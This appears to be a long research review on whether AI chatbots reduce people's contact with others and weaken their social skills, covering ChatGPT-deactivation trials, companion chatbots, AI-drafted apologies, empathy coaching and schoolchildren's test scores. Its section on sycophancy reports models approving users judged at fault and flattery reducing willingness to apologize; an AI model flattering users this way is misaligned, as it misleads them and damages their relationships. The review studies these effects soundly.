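A new employee at an insurance company doesn't know how to set out a claims report. He could ask a colleague, who would find him an old one and might mention which manager hates long introductions. If he asks ChatGPT instead, he misses that conversation, but he may finish early enough to have a drink with a friend.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, describe both possibilities. A model may displace other people, either because the user asks it instead of them or because it takes over a task that would have brought them together. Or it may save the user time, which he can then spend with people. The result depends on which effect is larger:

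change in time with people = (time saved × share of it spent with people) − contact the model replaces

As a hypothetical example, suppose ChatGPT saves the man three hours a week and he spends a fifth of that time, 36 minutes, with friends. If it also replaces five ten-minute conversations at work each week, he spends 14 fewer minutes a week with other people. He might still prefer this if he values time with friends more than time with colleagues, because the formula weights both equally.

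Companion chatbots need a separate test because people rarely talk to them to save time. An evening spent talking to one may replace an evening with friends or fill hours the user would have spent alone. It may also change how much they want company the next day.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Most research on chatbots and loneliness concerns companionship, which accounts for very little of what people do with ChatGPT. Dora Zhao and colleagues studied practical use by taking AI away from people who were used to having it. Zhao, the study's lead author, says in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) that many earlier experiments looked at what happens when people start using AI, while her team wanted to know the effects of sustained use.

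Between May and July 2026, researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Of these, 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in participants' past conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. The comparison group had a one-day break instead of none so that participants would find it harder to guess the study's purpose.

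A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Participants filled in several longer surveys and 11 short daily ones. The results below compare how much the two groups changed from where they started:

| Outcome | Two-week group compared with one-day group |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 SD |
| Loneliness two weeks after the study | −0.16 SD |
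| In-person interaction | +0.18 SD |
| Number of people they interacted with each day | +0.15 SD |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 SD |
| Time spent socializing each day | +0.13 SD (not significant) |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 SD (not significant) |
| Mood and general well-being | No significant difference |

These effects are small. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.10 SD means that the average person in the two-week group was less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group. According to the abstract, the break significantly increased time spent socializing, but the average difference over the two weeks could be due to chance. The gap did grow significantly from day to day, as one would expect if people needed time to make plans.

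Zhao and colleagues found no change in mood or well-being, and they note that Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) also found little change in well-being over a similar period.

The experiment doesn't support the idea that people use the time AI saves them to see other people. If they did, participants should have seen fewer people after losing the assistant, but they saw more. Their working hours didn't change. Those with fixed hours may have got less done without AI rather than worked longer, but nobody measured how much work they completed.

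### Did people take the model's place?

An increase in contact doesn't prove that people had been asking ChatGPT things they would otherwise have asked each other. At the end of the break, the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed and used a language model to sort the answers by topic. About 42% described an improvement, about the same share described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed interactions.

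In 7.7% of the answers, people said they had turned to someone for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some had asked relatives for recipes, and others had brainstormed with colleagues. This is the most direct evidence of social displacement in the study, but it comes from only about 20 people, assuming that everyone who finished the break answered. Slightly more (9.2%) mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices. For them, giving up AI may have had much the same effect as giving up social media, which led people to do more offline in earlier experiments.

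Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the extra socializing explained the fall in loneliness. People who were spending more time with others after one week, or enjoying it more, tended to be less lonely at the end, and the researchers attributed part of the effect to each. But they randomized only who gave up AI, so people who were already becoming less lonely for another reason might well have gone out more in the first week.

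People who used ChatGPT for three hours a day didn't gain more from giving it up than those who used it for 20 minutes. This fits displacement poorly, because heavier users should gain more if ChatGPT takes the place of other people. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so long-standing users may have got out of the habit of asking anyone else. That is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

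### Reasons for caution

The two-week group knew they had given up AI and reported their own loneliness and social life, so some may have noticed a pleasant lunch with a colleague because they expected the break to do them good. The comparison group's one-day break only partly solves this problem. However, people who wanted to make life without AI sound good would probably have reported better moods too, and on average the two-week group reported no change in mood.

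The two-week group also had a much larger financial incentive to stay in the study. People could earn an $80 bonus for completing the two-week break but only $5.71 for the one-day break. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey of the main study, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were becoming less lonely, their absence would make the two-week break look better than it was.

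A rough calculation suggests that uneven dropout can't easily explain the whole effect. About 37 more people left the one-day group than would have left at the other group's rate. For their absence to create a gap of 0.10 SD, their loneliness would have had to fall by about 0.7 SD more than that of the people who stayed. Zhao and colleagues also reweighted the results to account for who had left, and got estimates similar in size and direction. But dropout could still have produced part of the difference.

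Dropout could matter more for the follow-up, which only 442 of the original 625 people completed. The gap in loneliness was larger at the follow-up than during the break, although participants were free to use AI again. Perhaps people had kept up the friendships they had revived. They also said they were using AI less than the one-day group, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference.

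The size of the effect is uncertain too. Zhao and colleagues planned the study to detect differences of 0.3 SD, three times the drop in loneliness they found. Surveying people repeatedly made the estimate more precise, but the reported figures still imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. Statistically significant results tend to be overestimates when a study is small relative to the effect being measured, so a larger trial might well find a smaller drop.

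Finally, the participants had all agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. A translator who earns her living with ChatGPT would probably have refused, and so might someone very attached to it. The result applies best to regular users who could manage without AI, and may not hold for those who depend on it most.

### Asking colleagues and classmates

Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, looked more closely at the decision whether to ask for help. They had 248 American office workers imagine doing various work tasks, mostly with AI and sometimes without it. After each one, participants rated how much they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback.

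On a five-point scale, participants wanted a colleague's help 0.24 points less when they had used AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points), followed by proofing (0.26). The drops for finding information and for getting reassurance about their own judgement were smaller and could have been due to chance. One participant thought AI would produce better ideas than co-workers. Some participants still wanted reassurance from a colleague who had been through the same project.

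Brainstorming and proofreading are parts of writing, so someone who uses AI to plan and check a report may get less practice at writing. They may also have less contact with the colleague who would otherwise have read the draft.

It made no significant difference whether participants imagined AI assisting them with the task or doing it for them. Asking a model to explain things seems better for learning than delegating work to it, but it may be no better for contact with other people. A student who writes every word of her essay and asks ChatGPT to point out the weak paragraphs still practises writing, but she no longer needs to ask her flatmate to read it.

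These are intentions about imaginary situations, and people may act differently with a real colleague. Chow and colleagues recruited only people who used AI at work at least a few times a week and didn't distrust it. Workers may also make up for lost contact in other ways. Chow and colleagues cite research in which frequent users of AI at work were lonelier but also felt a stronger need for company, which led them to help their colleagues more.

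Students have described similar changes in real life. For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), Hou, Man and colleagues interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities in 2024. Thirteen said that requests for help between students now often went through AI. One student pasted her classmates' questions into ChatGPT and passed on the answers. When they thanked her, she told them she had done nothing. Another said that if you admit you are struggling, someone will probably tell you to ask ChatGPT.

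A student who didn't use AI found that her friends now answered her questions with code from ChatGPT. Displacement can therefore affect people who never use a chatbot, because chatbots can change how their friends help them. An experiment like Zhao and colleagues' could miss some of this effect, since people who give up AI for two weeks still live among others who use it.

But 17 interviews can't show how common any of this is, and people may notice the change more easily in others than in themselves. One student said his classmates had become less social and asked each other fewer questions. When the interviewers asked whether this was true of him, he said it was, but only a little, and that he still compared solutions with his friends.

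### Relief from loneliness

Companion chatbots can make people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, reports experiments that compared talking to a companion chatbot with other activities. The chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger, according to De Freitas's later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard.

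The relief from loneliness recurred over a week of daily use but didn't build up from one session to the next. A widower who talks to an AI companion every evening may feel better each time without being any less lonely by the end of the week.

Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-term students to text another new student, talk to a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person were less lonely afterwards, and that the chatbot was no better than the journal. Loneliness fell by around 9% among the students who texted each other, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

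The comparison wasn't entirely even. De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly in person first, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Even so, a fellow student, unlike a chatbot, can become a friend or introduce someone to a group of people. Both sets of results could therefore be right, because a conversation with a chatbot can improve how someone feels that evening, while loneliness over weeks depends more on the people in their life.

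Neither result settles whether chatbots reduce contact with other people. If the widower talks to a companion chatbot at two in the morning, when everyone he knows is asleep, he gets some relief without giving up a conversation with anyone. If he talks to it at seven in the evening, when he used to phone his sister, the relief may be just as real, but he and his sister lose a conversation.

### Trials lasting several weeks

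In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in satisfaction with their social lives, or in whether they thought the activity had helped or harmed their relationships.

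With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 SD or more, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found. It also did not measure how many people participants saw or how long they spent with them.

Replika did make people want company more. After one week and again after two, its users rated their wish for company, support or someone to talk to almost half a point higher on a five-point scale than the people playing word games did. By the end of the third week, the difference was no longer significant. If chatbots satisfied people's need for company, this wish should have weakened. Talking to Replika may have reminded people that they would like to talk to someone, which could lead them either to phone a friend or to open the app again.

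Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues in which people encouraged to talk to chatbots about their feelings became more attached to the chatbots. But they also said they liked spending time with other people, increasingly so as the weeks went by.

The Replika users were not typical of people who choose a companion chatbot. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, only 22% of the Replika users said they had kept using it, while 62% of the word-game players said they had kept playing. The trial suggests that ten minutes a day with a companion chatbot does no great social harm to people who have little interest in one. It is much weaker evidence about people who spend every evening with a chatbot they consider a romantic partner.

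In a much larger trial, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to type or to speak with one of two versions of ChatGPT's voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

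By the end of the study, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less with other people. But every group used ChatGPT, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it had caused either change. They acknowledge that the season or holidays might have been the cause.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and socialized less at the end of the study, even after the researchers accounted for their initial loneliness and socializing. People are most likely to cite this finding as evidence of displacement, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Someone whose friends were away that month would have had more time for ChatGPT and fewer people to see. Average use was also only about five minutes a day, too little to replace an evening with friends. If such short conversations reduce contact, they probably do so by changing what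 people want to do with the rest of the day.

The random assignment to topics gives better evidence, but the paper is inconsistent about the topic closest to practical use. In the results section, the link between longer use and less socializing was weaker among people who discussed impersonal matters than among those who could talk about anything. In the discussion section, the researchers write that longer impersonal conversations led to less socializing. The reported coefficient supports the results section. Either way, most people would hardly have raised the assigned topics, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, with a colleague otherwise.

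### A year with Character.AI

Trials of a few weeks can't show how a habit develops over a year. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented personas such as fictional characters and romantic partners. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey.

People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and had also come to confide in them more and use them more for companionship. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The correlations were modest. Chatbot use that was one standard deviation more intensive was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Zhang and colleagues consider the results consistent with chatbot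 use displacing time with people.

These findings are equally consistent with the opposite explanation, that having little company leads people to use chatbots more. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's contact had fallen during the year. A woman who moved to a city where she knew nobody, for example, might have started using Character.AI more because she had so little company. The researchers took account of how participants had felt in the first survey, but they couldn't do the same for how often participants had seen their friends.

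Dropout makes the results harder to interpret. Only 37% of the original participants returned, largely because many had left the website where the researchers had recruited them. Those who used Character.AI most intensively at the start were less likely to return, as were those with higher well-being. The second survey may therefore have missed many heavy users who were doing well, which would make heavy use look worse than it is. It may equally have missed people who had become too withdrawn to answer online surveys, which would have the opposite effect. The researchers used a statistical correction for dropout, but they acknowledge that it can't remove all the bias.

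Another year-long study found evidence that loneliness and chatbot use each lead to the other. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults. The participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia and answered four surveys over the year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

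When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of how connected people felt, those who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't predict a significant fall in connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and warn against strong conclusions. Both measures cover people's feelings rather than how much contact they had, so neither directly tests whether chatbots replace contact with other people.

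### The kind of contact that people lose

The best evidence that AI reduces contact comes from practical use, although most public worry is about companions. It seems more likely than not that regular ChatGPT users see slightly fewer people because of it, but this depends heavily on one experiment that other researchers haven't repeated. The heaviest users of companions do seem to spend less time with people, but nobody has shown whether the use reduces contact or a lack of contact leads to the use. An experiment like Zhao and colleagues' in which committed users of Replika or Character.AI gave up their companions for a month would be a much better test than asking uninterested people to try one.

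The kind of contact matters as well as the amount. The people who gave up ChatGPT reported asking other people for recipes and talking through ideas at work. These exchanges are mostly short and friendly, but they require some skill. One student whom Hou and colleagues interviewed said that when you ask a person for help, you have to read their tone and notice whether they are in a hurry, whereas with ChatGPT "you don't have to be polite."

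Someone who asks fewer people for help gets less practice at asking, and may later have fewer people to turn to with a harder problem. But none of these researchers tested whether people became worse at asking for help, listening or settling a disagreement.

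## Do people get worse, or better, at dealing with others?

A man promises to help a friend move house. On the morning of the move he texts her that he is ill, then goes to the beach. She sees a photograph of him there and stops answering his messages.

To repair this, he has to work out what hurt her, which may be the lie more than the lack of help. He has to find words that don't sound like an excuse, then listen while she tells him what the day was like. People probably get better at this by doing it, sometimes badly. If a language model does part of it for him, he could get less practice even if he sees his friends as often as before.

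A man who may owe a friend an apology could ask a language model to write it, or to tell him whether he owes one. He could also talk to the model in the evenings because it is easier company than his friend. These uses might weaken his social skills, but rehearsing the conversation with the model playing his friend might improve them.

### When a model writes the apology

*ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (Wang and Luppi, 2026) uses the term "articulation labor" for the work of turning a feeling into words that another person can take in. Wang and Luppi collected 131 public posts, videos and articles about people who used AI to write to romantic partners or interpret their messages. Many users described the model as a translator. One wrote on Reddit that they already had the feeling and lacked only the right words.

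But finding the words also means thinking about the other person. If the man types "I'm sorry you were upset" and deletes it because she would feel blamed, he has practised seeing the quarrel from her side. Drafting the message requires predicting how she will react, so if he leaves the draft to a model, he does less of that thinking himself. Wang and Luppi don't extend this argument to a model that only corrects spelling.

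Some people may lose little by having a model help them express their feelings. Greeting cards and friends have long supplied words for feelings, and Wang and Luppi cite work suggesting that men are often brought up not to express theirs. A man who would otherwise have sent nothing gets more practice by editing a model's draft. He might also learn from the draft, as people learned from rewritten cover letters in Lira and colleagues' experiments.

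Wang and Luppi's examples can't show which outcome is more common. They searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", which are more likely to turn up secret or disputed use, and they didn't measure anyone's ability to apologize.

### How the friend judges the message

If the man's friend finds out that ChatGPT wrote the apology, she will probably think less of it. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six studies with nearly 4,000 people in the UK. Participants judged people who used AI more harshly than people who did the work themselves, particularly for love letters, apologies and wedding vows. In *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, Glikson and Asscher found that people thought a colleague's apology was less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when they knew that AI had helped write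 it. The effect was weaker if the sender had used AI only for translation or grammar.

One reason is that effort is evidence of remorse. Szanton et al. (2025) cite research in which people found an apology more sincere when it had required some sacrifice from the apologizer. A message that took four seconds required almost none. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that people see messages labeled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. The friend wants to know whether he is sorry, and she can no longer tell much from the wording.

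She may never suspect, however. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 Americans emails in four imaginary situations. Some participants learned that the sender had written the email, some that AI had generated it, and some that it could be either. The rest were told nothing, as in ordinary life. A reader who took the possibility of AI seriously would form an impression somewhere in between:

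impression when unsure = (chance the sender wrote it × impression if the sender wrote it) + (chance AI wrote it × impression if AI wrote it)

Suppose the friend would rate the man 8 out of 10 if he had written the apology and 5 if AI had. If she thinks there is a one in three chance that AI wrote it, she should rate him 7. Participants who were told nothing formed almost the same impressions as those who knew that the sender had written the email, as if there were no chance that AI had. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Molnar has since described a larger version of the study for the University of Michigan, with over 1,300 people and messages that included an emailed apology. Most of those people also didn't consider that AI might have written the messages.

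These emails were from imaginary people. A friend of ten years might well notice that the man has never used the phrase "I take full responsibility". If she doesn't, he gets her forgiveness without learning whether his own words could have earned it. The gap between the email and his own ability to apologize would show only when she wants to talk about it in person.

Good wording may also be a fairly small part of an apology. Szanton et al. cite a comparison in which a promise to "make it up" to the victim predicted forgiveness better than six other responses, including "I was wrong". A model can suggest that he spend a weekend painting her new kitchen, but he has to do the painting himself.

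### When a model takes his side

The man might instead tell a chatbot what happened and ask whether he did anything wrong. *From Content to Strategy* (Wan and Hwang, 2026) draws on interviews with 26 people who ask AI how to handle their relationships. Most said that friends and family tend to support them unconditionally, and they went to AI for a neutral opinion.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

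Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see what such approval does. In the first two, participants imagined having behaved badly in a dispute taken from the forum, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had set up to approve or disapprove. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they felt in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologizing or changing their behaviour. Compared with disapproval, approval had these effects:

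| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, first experiment | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, second experiment | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effect was smallest for real conflicts, where willingness to make amends fell by about half a point. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. This may be partly because the approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

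People rated the approving replies as better advice and were about 13% more willing to ask the same source again. Some called the approving models "objective" or "fair", the qualities Wan and Hwang's interviewees were looking for. Whether people believed the reply came from a person or from AI made no significant difference to their judgements of the conflict, so a flattering friend might do the same damage. But models flattered more often than people did in Cheng and colleagues' measurements.

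The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the gap may come from disapproval making people more apologetic than they would have been on their own. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared flattery with a neutral model in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the flattered group blamed the other person no more than the neutral group did, and was no worse at taking that person's perspective. This doesn't contradict the finding about making amends, because the outcomes are different, but it makes it less likely that a flattering chatbot stops people from seeing the other side.

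Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, which can't show whether people lose social skills over time. If a chatbot convinces the man that he deserved his day at the beach, he may not apologize to his friend, but he still knows how to. He has missed one chance to practise. He would lose the skill only if this happened so often that he got out of the habit of admitting fault.

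### When friends seem like hard work

Unlike a chatbot, the man's friend gets tired, disagrees with him and expects him to ask about her troubles. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who get plenty of affirmation without compromising or giving anything back have fewer chances to exercise basic social skills. They may also become less tolerant of friction in ordinary friendships. If so, the man might still see his friend every Friday but change the subject whenever she is annoyed with him.

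In one experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal problem with either a flattering or a neutral model, then think about discussing it with someone close to them. The flattered group expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD).

In a longer study, 1,364 people either used no AI or had 12 conversations over three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging model. The conversations covered topics chosen because approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. People who talked to the flattering model were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who talked to the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (0.20 SD), but they spent no less time with other people. By the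 end, they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives.

This is the best evidence that a model can change how people experience each other without reducing their contact, but it concerns flattery, not AI in general. The group without AI didn't take the weekly surveys that asked about satisfaction, so nobody knows whether people with the neutral model were more or less satisfied than they would have been with no model. The flattered group felt no less understood by other people than the neutral group, and scored the same on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong.

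A man can become less satisfied with his friends without treating them worse. He might treat them worse if he stops making an effort with people who now seem slow to understand him, or he might try harder to explain himself, which would be good practice. Ibrahim and colleagues say that flattery might affect perspective-taking and other social skills, but they didn't test how participants behaved towards anyone.

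The flattery may be hard to avoid. When 500 people tried all three kinds of model without knowing which was which, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They mostly chose it because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. They were no more likely than the other participants to say its advice was the most useful.

### Practising on a model

A model can also play the person who needs support, so that the user has to listen. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, had 968 American adults comfort a troubled character played by GPT-4o, such as someone who had lost a job or just learned that a parent had cancer. Each participant had three typed conversations of about four minutes, each with a different character.

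The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups, which differed in the help they got between conversations. They scored six behaviours. Three were desirable: encouraging the other person to say more, acknowledging their feelings and showing that one has understood. The other three were giving advice nobody asked for, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing the other person's feelings. The overall score is the desirable behaviours minus the undesirable ones:

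| Help between conversations | Overall gain over the group without help | Clearly improved | Clearly got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Two videos of a human coach, under a minute each | 0.55 SD | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| Comments from an AI coach on their own conversation | 0.98 SD | 21.6% | 0.4% |
| Videos and AI coach | 1.26 SD | 26.3% | 0.4% |

With the AI coach, people improved on all six behaviours, most of all in encouraging the other person to say more (0.59 SD) and in holding back advice (0.57 SD). These are large effects for so little training. Only 1.3% of the conversations in that group contained a complete phrase the coach had recommended, so people weren't just reciting its lines. People who practised without any help hardly changed, so the benefit came from being told what to do differently rather than from talking to a model.

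The size of the gain in standard deviations (SD) depends on which SD is used. The AI coach raised scores by about 2.9 points. Scores in the first conversation had an SD of 4.1 points, and by that measure the gain is closer to 0.7 SD than to 1.

GPT-4o also coached people and scored their conversations, using the same principles for both. People who followed its advice were therefore bound to score well, much like the people Lira and colleagues trained to write cover letters. To check the scores, Kumar and colleagues showed 150 other people pairs of conversations and asked which would make someone feel more heard. They picked the higher-scoring conversation 93% of the time when the scores were 10 points apart, but only 51% of the time when they were one point apart. The researchers estimate that an observer would prefer a coached conversation about two-thirds of the time, but their regression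 implies about 58% for a difference of 2.9 points. That is a real improvement, though a friend could easily miss it.

Nobody tested whether the gain carried over to a conversation with a real person or lasted until the next day. The session took about 20 minutes, and the gain was measured in the second and third conversations, straight after the coaching. Kumar and colleagues point out that they studied support between strangers, acquaintances and colleagues, not between close friends or partners, who share a history.

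If the man used a similar tool to rehearse his apology, a coach might point out that he spends three messages explaining how badly he needed a day off, which would be useful to know before he calls his friend. But he never left the simulated character alone with a wardrobe on the stairs, and he can close the window if the conversation goes badly. He might learn to say things like "that sounds really hard" and still find it difficult to sit through his friend's silence.

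Kumar and colleagues' study also gives a reason to doubt people's own reports that AI has made them better with others. Many of Wan and Hwang's interviewees believed that asking AI for advice had improved their empathy and communication, and the researchers suggest that people may need less advice as they learn from it. This is plausible, because someone who asks how to approach a quarrel still writes and says everything himself. But 87% of Kumar and colleagues' participants thought they had shown at least quite a bit of understanding, while GPT-4o judged that only 9% had done so effectively. Participants' ratings of themselves were almost unrelated to their scores. A few of Wan and Hwang's interviewees had instead begun to doubt themselves, but self-doubt isn't a good measure of how they deal with people either.

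### Training clinicians

Doctors and nurses have long trained for difficult conversations through role play, often with actors as patients. Kumar and colleagues based their coach partly on this tradition, helped by a colleague who had taught empathic communication to healthcare professionals for more than 20 years. Some medical educators now use chatbots as the patients. Students can practise breaking bad news, discussing a sexually transmitted disease or helping a patient choose between treatments, and can repeat the conversation as often as they like without distressing anyone.

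Students who do better in their second conversation with a chatbot than in their first may simply have got used to the chatbot, so their improvement may overstate what such practice achieves. To rule this out, a randomized trial would have to compare them with students who had ordinary teaching, and test both groups with an actor or a real patient. The results for people who practised without help in Kumar and colleagues' experiment suggest that a chatbot patient may teach little unless someone or something comments on the student's performance.

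Even a good result would be weak evidence about everyday chatbot use, because a medical student who practises breaking bad news is trying to learn and has to respond to someone else's distress. A man who tells a chatbot about his quarrel is usually not trying to learn anything, and they discuss his own distress.

### Measuring social skill over time

No study appears to have measured people's social skill before and after months of chatbot use. The longer studies measured other things. Guingrich and Graziano describe one in which 118 people talked to a chatbot called Mitsuku for three weeks while researchers tracked how much they liked it and confided in it. Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users for a year and measured their well-being and time with others.

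Denton and colleagues nevertheless write of mounting evidence that sustained use can degrade social skills. The works they cite for this are weaker than that suggests. The title of one calls for research on possible harms to human relationships, and another analyses teenagers' Reddit posts about their own overreliance. They also cite Cheng and colleagues, whose experiments concern intentions.

A proper test would need conversations with people, since someone could get better at talking to chatbots and worse at talking to friends. For example, two strangers could negotiate face to face over how to divide a sum of money. To test apologies, researchers could ask people to recall a time they let someone down and then apologize aloud, unprepared, to an actor who knows the story and responds.

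The test should also separate ability from willingness. Researchers could first record how people behave without instructions, then ask them to be as considerate as they can. If heavy chatbot users did worse only in the first part, they would have changed their habits but kept the skill. If they did worse in both, they would probably have lost some of the skill.

One conversation is a poor measure of a person, because anyone can have a bad day or a difficult partner. Kumar and colleagues dealt with this by calculating how much people's scores varied when nothing had been done to improve them. They counted someone as having clearly changed only if the change was larger than this variation could easily explain:

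change in score ÷ expected error of the change ≥ 1.96 (or ≤ −1.96 for a decline)

Suppose a person's score varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure). If researchers score one conversation before a year of chatbot use and one after, the standard error of the change is 3 × √(1 + 1), or about 4.2 points. They could be confident that someone had got worse only if her score fell by more than 8 points. If they average four conversations each time, the standard error falls to 3 × √(¼ + ¼), or about 2.1 points, and a fall of just over 4 points would be enough. This noise may be why only about a fifth of the people with the AI coach clearly improved, even though the average gain was large.

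Friends and colleagues could report behaviour that researchers can't observe in a laboratory, such as whether someone still calls after a quarrel. They could answer the same questions about the person at the start and end of the year. But their own standards might shift over that time, since most of them will be using chatbots too. It would help if strangers also scored recordings of the person from both dates without knowing which came first.

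## Who stands to lose most, and who gains?

A language model that has no effect on average may still harm some people and help others. The effect depends largely on what people can already do, because a child may never develop a skill that an older adult already has and could only lose. People who find writing or conversation unusually hard may gain the most from a model's help, but they also have the strongest reason to depend on it.

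| Group | Main worry | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolchildren and students | Never learning to write or to deal with others | An explanation when nobody else is around to give one |
| Beginners at work | Never developing a professional's judgement | Good examples to learn from |
| Experts | Losing a skill through disuse | Less routine work |
| Second-language writers and people with dyslexia | Less practice in the language or in writing | Writing things they would otherwise have avoided |
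| Autistic and socially anxious people | Avoiding people | Practice without embarrassment |
| Lonely people | Less contact, and perhaps less skill later | Relief |

### Schoolchildren

A Pew Research Center survey found that 54% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 have used a chatbot for schoolwork, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). In 2024 the figure was 26%, but that survey asked only about ChatGPT.

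Some of the widest-ranging evidence on chatbot use and learning comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. In the 2025 round, an average of about one in five pupils across OECD countries said they used chatbots for schoolwork almost daily, while 14% never or almost never used one for any of the purposes in the survey, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*. Pupils who never or almost never had AI draft their writing assignments scored 509 in science, compared with 481 for those who did so almost every day, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). PISA scores have a standard deviation of roughly 100, so the gap is nearly 0.3 standard deviations.

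The OECD warns that its PISA results don't necessarily mean AI lowered anyone's scores, although Hong (2026), in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, writes that PISA found AI had led to a decline in skills. Some of the results are hard to explain if AI use simply harms learning. Pupils who used AI to summarize texts twice a year or less scored lower than those who did so between once a month and twice a week. Two summaries a year can hardly reduce anyone's practice much, so these pupils must differ in some other way. Pupils who used AI weekly "to help me learn" did about as well as non-users from similar backgrounds.

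Non-users tended to come from poorer homes than frequent users, so family background doesn't explain why they did well. Earlier ability might, but PISA tests each pupil only once, so it can't show who was already behind. The 28-point gap is in science scores, which are weak evidence of how well these pupils write.

According to Hong, PISA found that the share of "hasty readers", who rush through a text and give quick but wrong answers, almost doubled between 2018 and 2025. Someone who reads this way would be bad at checking a model's work. But ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, more than halfway through that period, and PISA scores had already been falling for years.

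*AI chatbots hurt Canadian teens' education, says McGill prof* (MobileSyrup, October 2026) described a new study as showing that greater reliance on AI is causing teenagers to score worse on academic tests. A link between reliance and low scores can't show that one causes the other, for the same reason as in PISA.

The Turkish mathematics experiment is still the stronger evidence of cause, but the 30-month study of Chinese pupils points the same way. The headline of Rogelberg (2026), *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%*, gives the size of both changes.

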